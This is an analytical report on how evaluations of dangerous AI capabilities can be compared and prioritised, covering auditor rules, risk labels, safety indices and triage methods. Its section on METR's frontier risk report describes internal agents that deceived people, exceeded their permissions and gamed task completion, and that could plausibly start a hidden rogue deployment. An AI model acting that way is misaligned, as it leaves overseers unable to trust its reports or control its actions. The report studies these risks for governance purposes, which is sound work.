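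The registry's independence rules also bar auditors from assessing their own work or assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, which could help investigators work out after an accident whether an adjustment had been justified. Registration isn't an endorsement by the state, so it doesn't show that an auditor is competent to test a frontier model.

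The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says these organisations will assess AI models and must have appropriate expertise and credible methods. Working groups will help identify safety standards. If those standards included an adjustment record, assessors would have a common list of things to check, though a developer with a weak adjustment could still decline to take part.

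MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, expects other states to follow California in 2027.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could check an adjustment more thoroughly than an annual auditor. They might see the discount rule before the test begins, inspect the customer list, and notice within days that somebody had built a public app. They could also check claims about internal use and isolation, which outsiders can barely test.

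Outside evaluators can check a context adjustment only if the terms of their agreement with the company allow it. They would need access to the deployment systems as well as the models, because testing a model doesn't show who else is using it. They would also need the right to publish their disagreements without the company's approval. Without that right, they might help the company correct its ranking, but everyone else would still have to take the ranking on trust.

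## Can findings from different organisations share one ranking?

Two results belong in the same ranking only if the difference between them comes from the models or their deployments. If two companies tested in different ways, the difference may come from the testing. An outsider could therefore confirm every adjustment that one company makes and still be unable to compare its findings with another company's.

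### What has to match

| Condition | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Task set | One tester uses a whole benchmark, and another uses an easier part of it |
| Harness | One model runs in software designed for it, and its rival doesn't |
| Elicitation effort | One team spends a month improving its prompts, and another runs the test once |
| Model version | One result is for an early snapshot, and the other is for the released model |
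| Safeguards | One model can refuse, and the other has had its refusals removed |
| Scoring rule | One tester counts cheating as failure, and another counts it as success |
| Threshold definition | "High" means help for beginners at one company and help for experts at another |

Results can share a name without meeting these conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The score comes from MATH-500, a smaller set of questions, so it shouldn't be ranked with scores on the full benchmark. Sources may also list a model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and a reader can't tell from the names whether the testers used the same version.

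The harness can affect a score more than the choice of model does. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. ARC-AGI-3 is a general benchmark, so neither score measures a dangerous capability. But hacking a network is also a long task, so a similar change of harness could plausibly change a hacking score substantially.

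The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which is right for a ranking. Someone estimating what a determined attacker could do with Astra would care more about the 99.9% figure, because attackers can choose their harness. To rank models by what such an attacker could do, a tester would have to give every model a harness that suits it equally well.

Elicitation effort is harder to compare because testers rarely measure it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that only seven of 12 companies' policies include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. Low scores from the other five companies therefore need extra caution.

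Some findings can be ranked even though the test conditions differed. Suppose a model called Larch breaks into a test network in 70% of runs with its safeguards on, and another called Poplar does so in 40% with its safeguards off. The difference in safeguards favours Poplar, but it still scored far lower, so Larch is very probably better at breaking into that network. If the scores were reversed, Poplar's lead might come entirely from having its safeguards off.

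### When "high" and "critical" mean different things

Companies' risk labels might already provide a common scale, since a developer can attach a label like "high" to the result of any test. The table compares how companies define their labels for chemical and biological weapons. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft use the wording that METR collected in December 2025, and Anthropic's entries use the definitions it applied to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

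| Company and label | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Produce and deploy a known type of weapon |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
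| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled person, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one in the expert's case |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological one |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
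| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or develop a highly dangerous novel one in the expert's case |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, so the Google DeepMind and Microsoft definitions also cover nuclear weapons.)

The word "critical" has at least three meanings across organisations. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds critical capability levels and defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, so its first level for weapons is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Microsoft would call a model Critical if it made a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that can help experts or do the work without people.

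The definitions also describe the same people differently. Microsoft gives someone with a science or engineering education as an example of a medium-skilled actor, while OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice". Google DeepMind sorts people by resources instead of knowledge, so its threshold would cover a virologist with no money but not a rich amateur with a biology degree. Of these two, OpenAI's High would cover only the amateur.

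The same evidence could lead to a serious-risk label at one company and no label at another. Suppose a trial shows that a model helps science graduates make a known virus but doesn't help them spread it. This appears to meet OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's CB-1 and Microsoft's High, read literally, also require help with deploying or delivering the weapon, so the model would meet neither. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how much expected harm the model adds.

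The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. If a good video course on laboratory work appeared in 2026, it would reduce a model's uplift under Google DeepMind's definition, since people could learn from the course instead, but not under OpenAI's, because the course didn't exist in 2021.

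Labels can also reflect safeguards. Microsoft's Low tier includes models that don't respond to questions about developing and delivering these weapons. Taken literally, this definition would rate a very capable model Low if it always refused. The same model could be High under OpenAI's definition, which is based on ability. A ranking that used both labels would mix residual risk with inherent risk.

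The companies use different wording but agree to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus around a "non-expert uplift" threshold, and all four companies in the table have a tier that roughly matches it. This overlap can help regulators decide which models need attention, but the labels are not interchangeable.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, while Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers. These findings don't show that Astra is better at hacking, because the companies used different definitions and tests. A missing label is even less informative. According to METR, Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation but OpenAI's and Anthropic's don't list it, so a model from either of those two could be highly manipulative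 without crossing any threshold.

Labels are most useful for comparing models from one company under one version of its policy, because definitions can change between versions. For example, Anthropic's earlier policy used tiers called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which included nuclear and radiological weapons, and it defined the upper tier by how much a model helped moderately resourced state programmes. A ranking that covers several companies should compare the test results themselves with one threat model.

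### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Someone can avoid the problem of labels by testing every company's models in the same way. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, does this on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform uses three numbers:

- a Capability Score, based on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills
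- a Safety Score, based on tests such as how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks
- a Risk Index, which combines the two and is higher for models that are more capable or less safe

One simple way to combine them is to multiply the capability score by the share of safety points the model failed to earn. A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 75 would get 80 × 25% = 20. The table applies this illustrative rule to five invented models.

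| Model | Weights | Capability | Safety | Index | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | Closed | 80 | 75 | 20 | Yes |
| Oak | Open | 80 | 75 | 20 | Yes |
| Yew | Closed | 60 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Holly | Closed | 50 | 60 | 20 | No |
| Juniper | Closed | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | Yes |

The last column uses Concordia's Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Holly is not on it because Yew is more capable and less safe.

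The frontier doesn't depend on any formula, so nobody can change it by adjusting the weights. But it can include models that pose little risk. Juniper is on the frontier only because it has the lowest safety score, even though it can do almost nothing dangerous. The most capable model will also be on it, however safe it is. Being on the frontier is therefore a reason to look at a model more closely, but it doesn't determine how the model ranks against the others.

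Elm, Oak and Holly have the same index, but Oak should worry us most because its weights are open. Once somebody posts a copy with the refusals removed, Oak's safety score could fall almost to zero and its index could rise to nearly 80. That would put it above Yew, which has the highest index among the models as released.

An index should show open and closed models separately, or give an open model credit only for safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. RAND's index of biological tools already accounts for accessibility.

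#### The 2025 results and later editions

Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. The highest index that any model had reached rose in all four areas over the previous year.

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures track the highest risk recorded so far, so they can't fall. They show that the riskiest model got riskier, but not that the typical model did. Risk stayed low in every area for the GPT and Claude families. For several Chinese families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, it rose and then fell in the three misuse areas. Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply.

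The low index for GPT and Claude depends partly on their safeguards. GPT and Claude were the only families whose models consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreaking methods.

Results also depended heavily on the choice of safety test. On the SciKnowEval benchmark, 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biological requests, compared with only 15% of models on SOSBench-Bio. A safety score that gave more weight to SciKnowEval would make many models look safer, even if the models themselves were unchanged.

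Organisations may report different scores even on a well-known benchmark. Concordia's highest score on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks in SaferAI's study, was 40%. SaferAI's researchers used 55% as the best score available in October 2025, only slightly later. The gap is six tasks. A newer model, more attempts or a better harness could explain it, so a ranking that mixed the two organisations' scores could easily get the order wrong.

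In May, Concordia AI used its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, to announce a later edition covering the first quarter of 2026. The main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

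A severalfold rise is much larger than any of the increases in the 2025 report. It may reflect more dangerous models, but it could also come partly from changes in the new version of the platform. Scoring the same older models with both versions would show whether the platform contributed. Without that check, the 2025 and 2026 numbers shouldn't be plotted on the same graph.

Concordia's staff worked with employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops large models, on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists contributors from both. An organisation that ranks a company's models should disclose that it also works with the company. The collaboration doesn't show that Concordia's scores are biased, and people who write good guidance probably need to talk to developers.

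### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, also runs its own tests on different companies' models. Its dashboard has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the risk leaderboard averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is for answering biology questions that could help with weapons |
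| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model withstands jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give deliberately false answers |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with an average of 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. One organisation ran the same six tests on all the models, so this comparison is much fairer than one between two companies' own reports.

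The six-test average doesn't rank models by dangerous capability. None of the tests measures hacking skill, and only the virology test directly concerns help with biological weapons. That test has the same weight as the overconfidence test. If one model scored 100 on virology, the worst possible result, and another scored 0, the first could still have the better average by scoring more than 20 points lower on each of the other five tests. Anyone worried about biological weapons should use the virology score instead of the average.

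Concordia and the Center for AI Safety both call their result a Risk Index, but the two indices measure different things. Concordia's index goes up when a model becomes better at dangerous tasks, even if its behaviour stays the same. The Center's index mostly measures behaviour, so a model could become much better at hacking without its score changing.

Claude did well on both organisations' assessments in 2025, which is some evidence that its safeguards and behaviour were good at the time. The two results aren't fully independent, though, because both organisations used the honesty test MASK.

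### One assessment of four companies

Both indices cover models that outsiders can access. METR wanted to study the agents that companies use internally, which may be more capable and can work inside systems that outsiders never see. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, therefore assesses internal agent use at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) instead of scoring individual models.

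METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how quickly the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. According to an apparently machine-written summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave some of this information by answering a detailed questionnaire.

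METR organised the evidence under three headings, as a detective might: means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the findings.

- Means: agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if it was cheap to check progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.
- Motive: when tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
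- Opportunity: companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that the companies' agents might plausibly have both tried to start a small rogue deployment and succeeded, but that they weren't capable enough to make one highly robust. For example, they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so this conclusion is already old. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

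Assessing a company makes sense for this threat model. A company may use several models at once and replace them before the public hears about them, and the danger depends on its monitoring and security as well as on the models. METR thinks that, for misalignment, repeating such assessments periodically is more promising than assessing one model at release. However, a company assessment's result can't go into a list of models, because much of the evidence concerns the company.

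The report doesn't support a ranking of the four companies either. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, and the rules for publishing evidence would have made a ranking unreliable.

- Companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and could have it removed or made anonymous. METR noted a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions.
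- Any company could leave without public notice before approving its information for publication.
- In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because it depends on good relationships with companies.

Suppose two companies each told METR about five serious incidents, and one approved all five for publication while the other approved two. A reader who counted published incidents would rank the more open company as more dangerous. Companies can also withdraw quietly, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

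Still, METR had more freedom than in its earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after their comments. It also stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The conclusion about the four companies as a group is therefore more credible than any attempt to distinguish between them.

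### How often do different testers agree?

If different organisations usually got the same score for the same model, it would matter less who ran the test. Evaluation Cards, an open tool that Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, can be used to check whether they do. It combines 101,843 results from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

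The tool's comparability signal looks for results with the same model, benchmark and scoring measure. If there are at least two, it checks whether their scores differ by more than 5%. If they do, it shows the reader which recorded settings differed, such as the number of worked examples in the prompt.

The signal can rarely be used, because only one party had publicly reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Those combinations have no second result to show whether the first is reliable.

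Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the results differed by more than 5%. They also give a much lower rate of 7.2% for combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, so the amount of disagreement depends heavily on how one groups the results. Neither figure comes from a random sample of dangerous-capability tests.

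A flag doesn't show whether either score is wrong, or which one. The 5% limit is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error. If two careful testers each made 50 attempts with a model that succeeds 60% of the time, their scores would differ by more than the limit in about 60% of cases. Two testers might also get the same score because a better harness raised one score by as much as an easier scoring rule raised the other.

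Missing information makes disagreements hard to explain. For 96.5% of the results the researchers checked, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and for 95.6% it left out the limit on the length of the model's answer. For tests where a model acts as an agent, no source gave the plan for the test or the limits on the agent's work. Such limits can determine how capable a model appears, as AISI's cap on tokens did.

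Developers documented their tests less fully than outsiders did. Across 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both had published a result, outsiders documented an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers documented 0.0%. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would help close this gap if developers followed it.

The figures are somewhat better for safety benchmarks, where 0.8% of the reporting came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. However, many of the tests that matter for dangerous capabilities have an agent work on a computer network, so the 15.1% figure may be more relevant to them.

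### Grading companies is a different exercise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index that gives companies letter grades for their safety practices. It can be mistaken for a ranking of dangerous models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures.

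The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers how well they have prepared to prevent catastrophes from very advanced AI. None scored above C−, and most got D or lower. The index also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or cancelling pledges to pause if their models approached a dangerous limit.

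These grades could help someone decide which companies to trust with a powerful model, but they can't be converted into findings about the models, because how careful a company is doesn't determine how dangerous its models are. If they were converted, every Claude model would get Anthropic's grade, from an old one that can barely hack to Mythos 5.1.

The grades also depend on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the reviewers had survey answers from only five of the nine companies because Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond. A company that discloses little may deserve a poor grade for transparency, but that isn't evidence about what its models can do. Axios also notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, which is relevant because the grades depend on judgement.

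### Which comparisons hold up

The table puts the most reliable comparisons first.

| Comparison | Can the results share a ranking? |
|---|---|
| One independent tester, same conditions | Yes, for that test |
| One developer testing its own models under the same conditions | Usually, among that developer's models |
| Different testers, same test, with every setting published | Provisionally, if they have also tested a model in common |
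| Different tests, judged against one threat model | Only in broad groups |
| Two developers' own reports, with different or missing settings | No |

AISI's results are an example of the top row. AISI found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by its 2025 trends report. Because AISI tested many companies' models with its own evaluations, most of a rise that large probably comes from improvements in the models.

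If one organisation can't test everything, a model that two organisations have both tested can help connect their results. Suppose one tester gets 70% for Spruce and 60% for Pine, while another gets 55% for Elder and 40% for Pine. Pine's lower score at the second tester suggests that the second tester's version of the test is harder. Spruce beat Pine by 10 points and Elder beat it by 15, so Elder may well be the more capable model, even though its raw score is 15 points below Spruce's.

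This assumes that the change of tester affects all three models about equally. The assumption would fail if the second tester used a harness designed for Elder, as the two ARC-AGI-3 results show. Several shared models from different companies would make such a failure easier to detect, because their scores should all drop by roughly the same amount between testers if the assumption holds.

Developers' own reports come last because their test conditions are the least well documented and the developers have an interest in the result. A company's report that its model wrote 245 working exploits is still good evidence of a serious capability, especially since the company has little reason to exaggerate the danger to regulators. But it can't show whether a rival's model, which was tested differently, would have written more under the same conditions. The two findings should stay in separate lists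 until someone tests both models the same way.

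## Which findings should be dealt with first?

A developer with dozens of findings can't deal with them all at once. Software makers have the same problem. *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, from CERT/CC, an American organisation that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains that they need priorities because patching every known flaw would take more resources than they have. The order depends on the ranking method as well as the findings, and the finding with the highest risk isn't always the one to work on first.

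### Three findings

Suppose one developer has these three findings. All the numbers about them are invented.

- A is a cyber finding about a service for vetted users. Some attackers get through the vetting and carry out 2 extra attacks a year, each causing $50 million of damage.
- B is a biological finding about an open-weight model that the developer will release in a month. From then on, there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that does $50 billion of harm.
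- C is a finding about an AI agent that the developer uses inside the company. There is a 1% chance each year that the agent exceeds its instructions and does $1 billion of harm.

Like real estimates of expected harm, these come with ranges.

| Finding | How often (range) | Harm each time | Expected harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 attacks a year (0.4 to 10) | $50 million | $100 million | $20 million to $500 million |
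| B | 0.1% a year (0.005% to 2%) | $50 billion | $50 million | $2.5 million to $1 billion |
| C | 1% a year (0.1% to 5%) | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million to $50 million |

The central estimates rank the findings A, B, C. NVIDIA's formula, which multiplies points for frequency, severity and observability, gives no order.

| Finding | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
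| A | High: 4 | Intermittent and rapid: 1 + 1 | Easily detectable and uniform: 0.5 + 1 | 12 |
| B | Very low: 1 | Permanent and rapid: 2 + 1 | Latent and random: 2 + 2 | 12 |
| C | Low: 2 | Intermittent and rapid: 1 + 1 | Latent and uniform: 2 + 1 | 12 |

The three findings tie, although A's expected harm is ten times C's.

### Two rank reversals

The order of A and B reverses if the developer uses the top of each range instead of the central estimate. B then comes first at $1 billion, followed by A at $500 million and C at $50 million. B overtakes A because the top of its range is 20 times its central estimate, while A's is only five times.

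A change of context can also reverse the order. Suppose the developer opens A's service to the public, which leads to ten times as many attacks. The developer also offers B only through a vetted service instead of releasing its weights, and this cuts the probability of an attack to a tenth of what it was.

| Finding | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $1 billion | $200 million to $5 billion |
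| B | $50 million | $5 million | $250,000 to $100 million |
| C | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million to $50 million |

The order is now A, C, B. C has moved up a place even though nobody has changed or retested the agent. It passed B only because of the restriction on B. A was already first, and opening it to the public only increased its lead.

B's expected harm was five times C's, so B drops to last place only if the restriction removes more than 80% of its risk. If vetting removed only 70%, B's expected harm would still be $15 million and it would stay second. The developer would therefore need good evidence that vetting removes more than 80% of the risk before ranking B below C.

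NVIDIA's scores barely change with any of this. A already has the highest frequency score and B the lowest, so A's can't rise and B's can't fall. An assessor might give B a lower detectability score because a host can watch for suspicious requests, which would reduce B's total from 12 to 9. But A's total would stay at 12 even if attacks rose tenfold.

### Dominance

Looking for dominance is one way to avoid a combined score. A finding dominates another if it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one, so no choice of weights can reverse their order.

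Dominance often doesn't determine which finding to deal with first. In the original context, A causes harm most often but does the least damage each time, B is the reverse, and C is in the middle on both counts, so none of the three dominates another.

The developer could instead compare the low, central and high estimates of expected harm. A and B are both worse than C on all three, so C comes last. A is worse than B on the low and central estimates, but B is worse on the high one, so their order is undecided. This ranking seems a fair summary of what the developer knows, but C could still turn out to be worse than A or B because the ranges overlap.

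After the change of context, A ranks above B and C because even its lowest estimate, $200 million, is above their highest. Only the order of B and C is now uncertain, since B has the higher upper estimate and C has the higher central one.

Dominance assumes that the list of counts is complete and that assessors can agree on the order of findings within each count. A longer list is less likely to omit a count, but it also makes dominance rarer. If the counts are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two findings dominates the other is one in two with two counts, but only one in 16 with five. Dominance is therefore most useful as a first step, to settle the easy comparisons before assessors debate weights.

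### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the score with a few questions, and the answers lead to an action. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does this for software flaws. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that the same flaw can matter a lot to one organisation and hardly at all to another. For example, the maker of a software library may want to fix a flaw quickly, while a company whose product never uses the faulty part has little reason for concern. SSVC therefore has separate trees for software suppliers, the organisations that run the software and the bodies that coordinate between them.

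CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* has a sample tree for organisations that run the software. It asks four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? (no, a public demonstration exists, or yes)
- How exposed is the system? (small, controlled or open)
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw? (no or yes)
- How badly could it affect people's safety and the organisation's work? (low, medium, high or very high)

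Each of the 72 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, though CERT/CC expects many organisations will want to resolve these flaws eventually, perhaps within 90 days. "Scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means using every available resource, even if normal operations have to stop.

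The tree is for flaws, not capabilities, so its terms have to be adapted for A, B and C. "Exploitation" here means that someone is already using the capability to do harm. Suppose this is true only of A. A and C could each stop an essential service and bankrupt several people, which counts as a high impact, and B could kill many people, which counts as very high.

| Finding | Exploitation | Exposure | Automatable | Impact | Priority | Priority after the context change |
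|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Controlled | Yes | High | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| B | No | Open | No | Very high | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| C | No | Small | No | High | Scheduled | Scheduled |

The tree handles A well. Public access changes its exposure from controlled to open, and its priority rises to immediate. (C's exposure would be controlled rather than small if other computers on its network could receive email, but its priority would be the same.)

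The result for B is harder to defend. The tree gives a model that might help someone start an epidemic, and that nobody can recall after its release, the same priority as routine maintenance because it puts so much weight on evidence of exploitation. With B, the first successful attack could cause the epidemic, whereas the first attacks on an ordinary software flaw usually give other organisations some warning.

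CERT/CC's explanation of the tree suggests a different answer for B. A note above the table says that a very high impact leads to out-of-cycle even without exploitation, but the table gives that result for only one of the six relevant combinations, which is not the one that applies to B.

An organisation can change any result it disagrees with, and CERT/CC encourages organisations to set their own responses. A developer could decide, for example, that every finding with very high impact requires out-of-cycle action. Changing one result leaves the other 71 as they were, which is an advantage over a formula. However, 42 of the 72 combinations lead to "scheduled", so many findings would tie, and a long list would still need some way to order the middle.

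The tree also assumes that there is something to apply, such as a patch or a temporary protection. CERT/CC notes that a protection can lower the priority by changing one of the answers, but a firewall rule that reduces a system's exposure counts only until someone changes the rule. The vetting of B's users likewise counts only until someone changes it.

#### A draft tree for AI agents

AIVSS v0.8 is OWASP's scoring system for flaws in AI agents. OWASP intends people to use it with SSVC, which it describes as a parallel project that would turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions about what to fix. AIVSS v0.8 itself doesn't use SSVC.

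CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of such a tree, and its introduction is still a placeholder. Its 27 combinations cover exploitation, the agent's autonomy, and how much damage a compromised agent could do. The three levels of autonomy are "copilot", which needs human oversight and can't run code, "specialist", which has significant autonomy in one area, and "prime mover", which can direct other systems and change its own logic.

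Of the three findings, C fits this draft best because it concerns an agent. If the agent is a specialist and $1 billion of harm would threaten the whole company, C's priority is out-of-cycle rather than scheduled. If the agent is a prime mover, the priority is immediate, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In the tree for ordinary software, only a flaw that attackers are already exploiting can have immediate priority.

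For an autonomous agent, the draft's approach seems better, because the agent might do serious damage before anyone has evidence of a problem. However, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends assessing autonomy periodically for the whole system rather than for each flaw. That saves work but can overstate the priority of a finding that has little to do with autonomy.

### Ranking by the worst plausible case

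Another option is to ignore the central estimates and rank findings by how bad things could plausibly get. This can mean two things, which produce different rankings.

| Meaning of "worst" | Order in the original context |
|---|---|
| Highest plausible expected harm per year | B ($1 billion), A ($500 million), C ($50 million) |
| Largest single event | B ($50 billion), C ($1 billion), A ($50 million) |

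B comes first either way, but A and C swap places. Ranking by the largest event ignores probability once a scenario is plausible enough to make the list. This makes it more useful for planning hospital capacity, which has to be sufficient whenever the event comes, than for allocating a safety budget.

Developers should usually rank findings by their highest plausible expected harm, but the order then depends on which values assessors count as plausible. Suppose each range leaves out the top 5% of possible values, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution. If B's assessor had left out the top 10% instead, B's upper estimate would fall from $1 billion to about $516 million, almost the same as A's. Assessors therefore have to use the same cut-off for every finding, and even then the ends of a range are usually its least reliable part.

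This method, like a safety buffer, can rank a poorly understood risk above a larger, well-understood one. That can still be useful, because it gives the developer a reason to test the poorly understood risk properly.

Even someone who isn't especially cautious has a reason to care about the top of the range. If the central estimates are medians, averaging over all possible values gives about $160 million a year for A and $260 million for B. B's average is higher because its range includes some very large values, even though there is only about a 37% chance that its true expected harm is above A's. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether "central estimate" means the median or the average, as well as on whether the developer is an optimist or a pessimist.

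### Why the largest risk may not be the most urgent

The methods so far mostly rank findings by how bad they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk management can help an organisation allocate its resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk. Ranking efforts gives a different order from ranking findings by severity, because a large risk may have no good remedy and a small one may take an afternoon to fix.

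Suppose each of the three findings, in its original context, has one possible fix. These numbers are invented too.

| Finding | Fix | Cost per year | Expected harm avoided per year (range) | Harm avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stronger filters, which halve the attacks | $5 million | $50 million ($10 million to $250 million) | $10 |
| B | A vetted service instead of open weights, which cuts the risk by 90% | $30 million | $45 million ($2.25 million to $900 million) | $1.50 |
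| C | Human approval for risky actions, which cuts the risk by 80% | $200,000 | $8 million ($800,000 to $40 million) | $40 |

The cost of B's fix is mostly the value of the research and products that people would have built with the weights. C has the smallest expected harm, but its fix prevents by far the most harm per dollar. The developer shouldn't choose which fix to fund first by that measure alone, though, because B's fix will soon be impossible.

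#### Can the developer undo the release?

If the developer installs A's filters a month late, the delay would add about $4 million in expected harm, but the filters would work just as well afterwards. A month's delay with C would add about $700,000. If the developer is a month late with B, the weights will already be public and the fix will no longer be possible, which would add $450 million in expected harm over ten years.

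Simkin and colleagues similarly say of NVIDIA's own products that there are fewer ways to reduce a model's risks once people can download it, though the remaining risk isn't always higher. If a new version moves into a higher risk category, NVIDIA also requires any resulting extra approval before release. For B, approval could make a difference only before release.

Whether a harm can be reversed is separate from whether a model's release can be. The *SSVC Calculator* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has an "irreversible" category for harms such as multiple deaths. An attack through either A or B could kill people, but the developer could close A's service the same day and could not reverse B's release.

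If the developer had already released B's weights, B would be just as dangerous but less urgent for the developer, which would have little left to decide. It would become more urgent for the people who screen DNA orders or prepare for epidemics.

#### How fast is the capability spreading?

The $450 million estimate holds only if nobody else releases a similar model for ten years. If a rival released one after six months, restricting B would prevent only about $22.5 million of expected harm. That is still more than the $15 million the restriction would cost over those six months, but the case for restricting B would be much weaker.

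For A, vetting and filters will only delay misuse, since AISI estimates that open-weight models are just months behind on cyber tasks. The developer should therefore warn likely victims now.

C could spread inside the company. If the number of agents doubles every three months and the risk grows in proportion, C's expected harm will pass A's current $100 million in about ten months. An approval rule is probably easier to introduce now than after every department depends on the agents.

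#### Would another test change the decision?

More testing is worth a delay only if the result could lead to a different decision. The filters for A cost $5 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm even at the bottom of the range. The approval rule for C is also worth its cost at the bottom of its range. Another test might improve the estimates, but the developer should introduce both fixes anyway.

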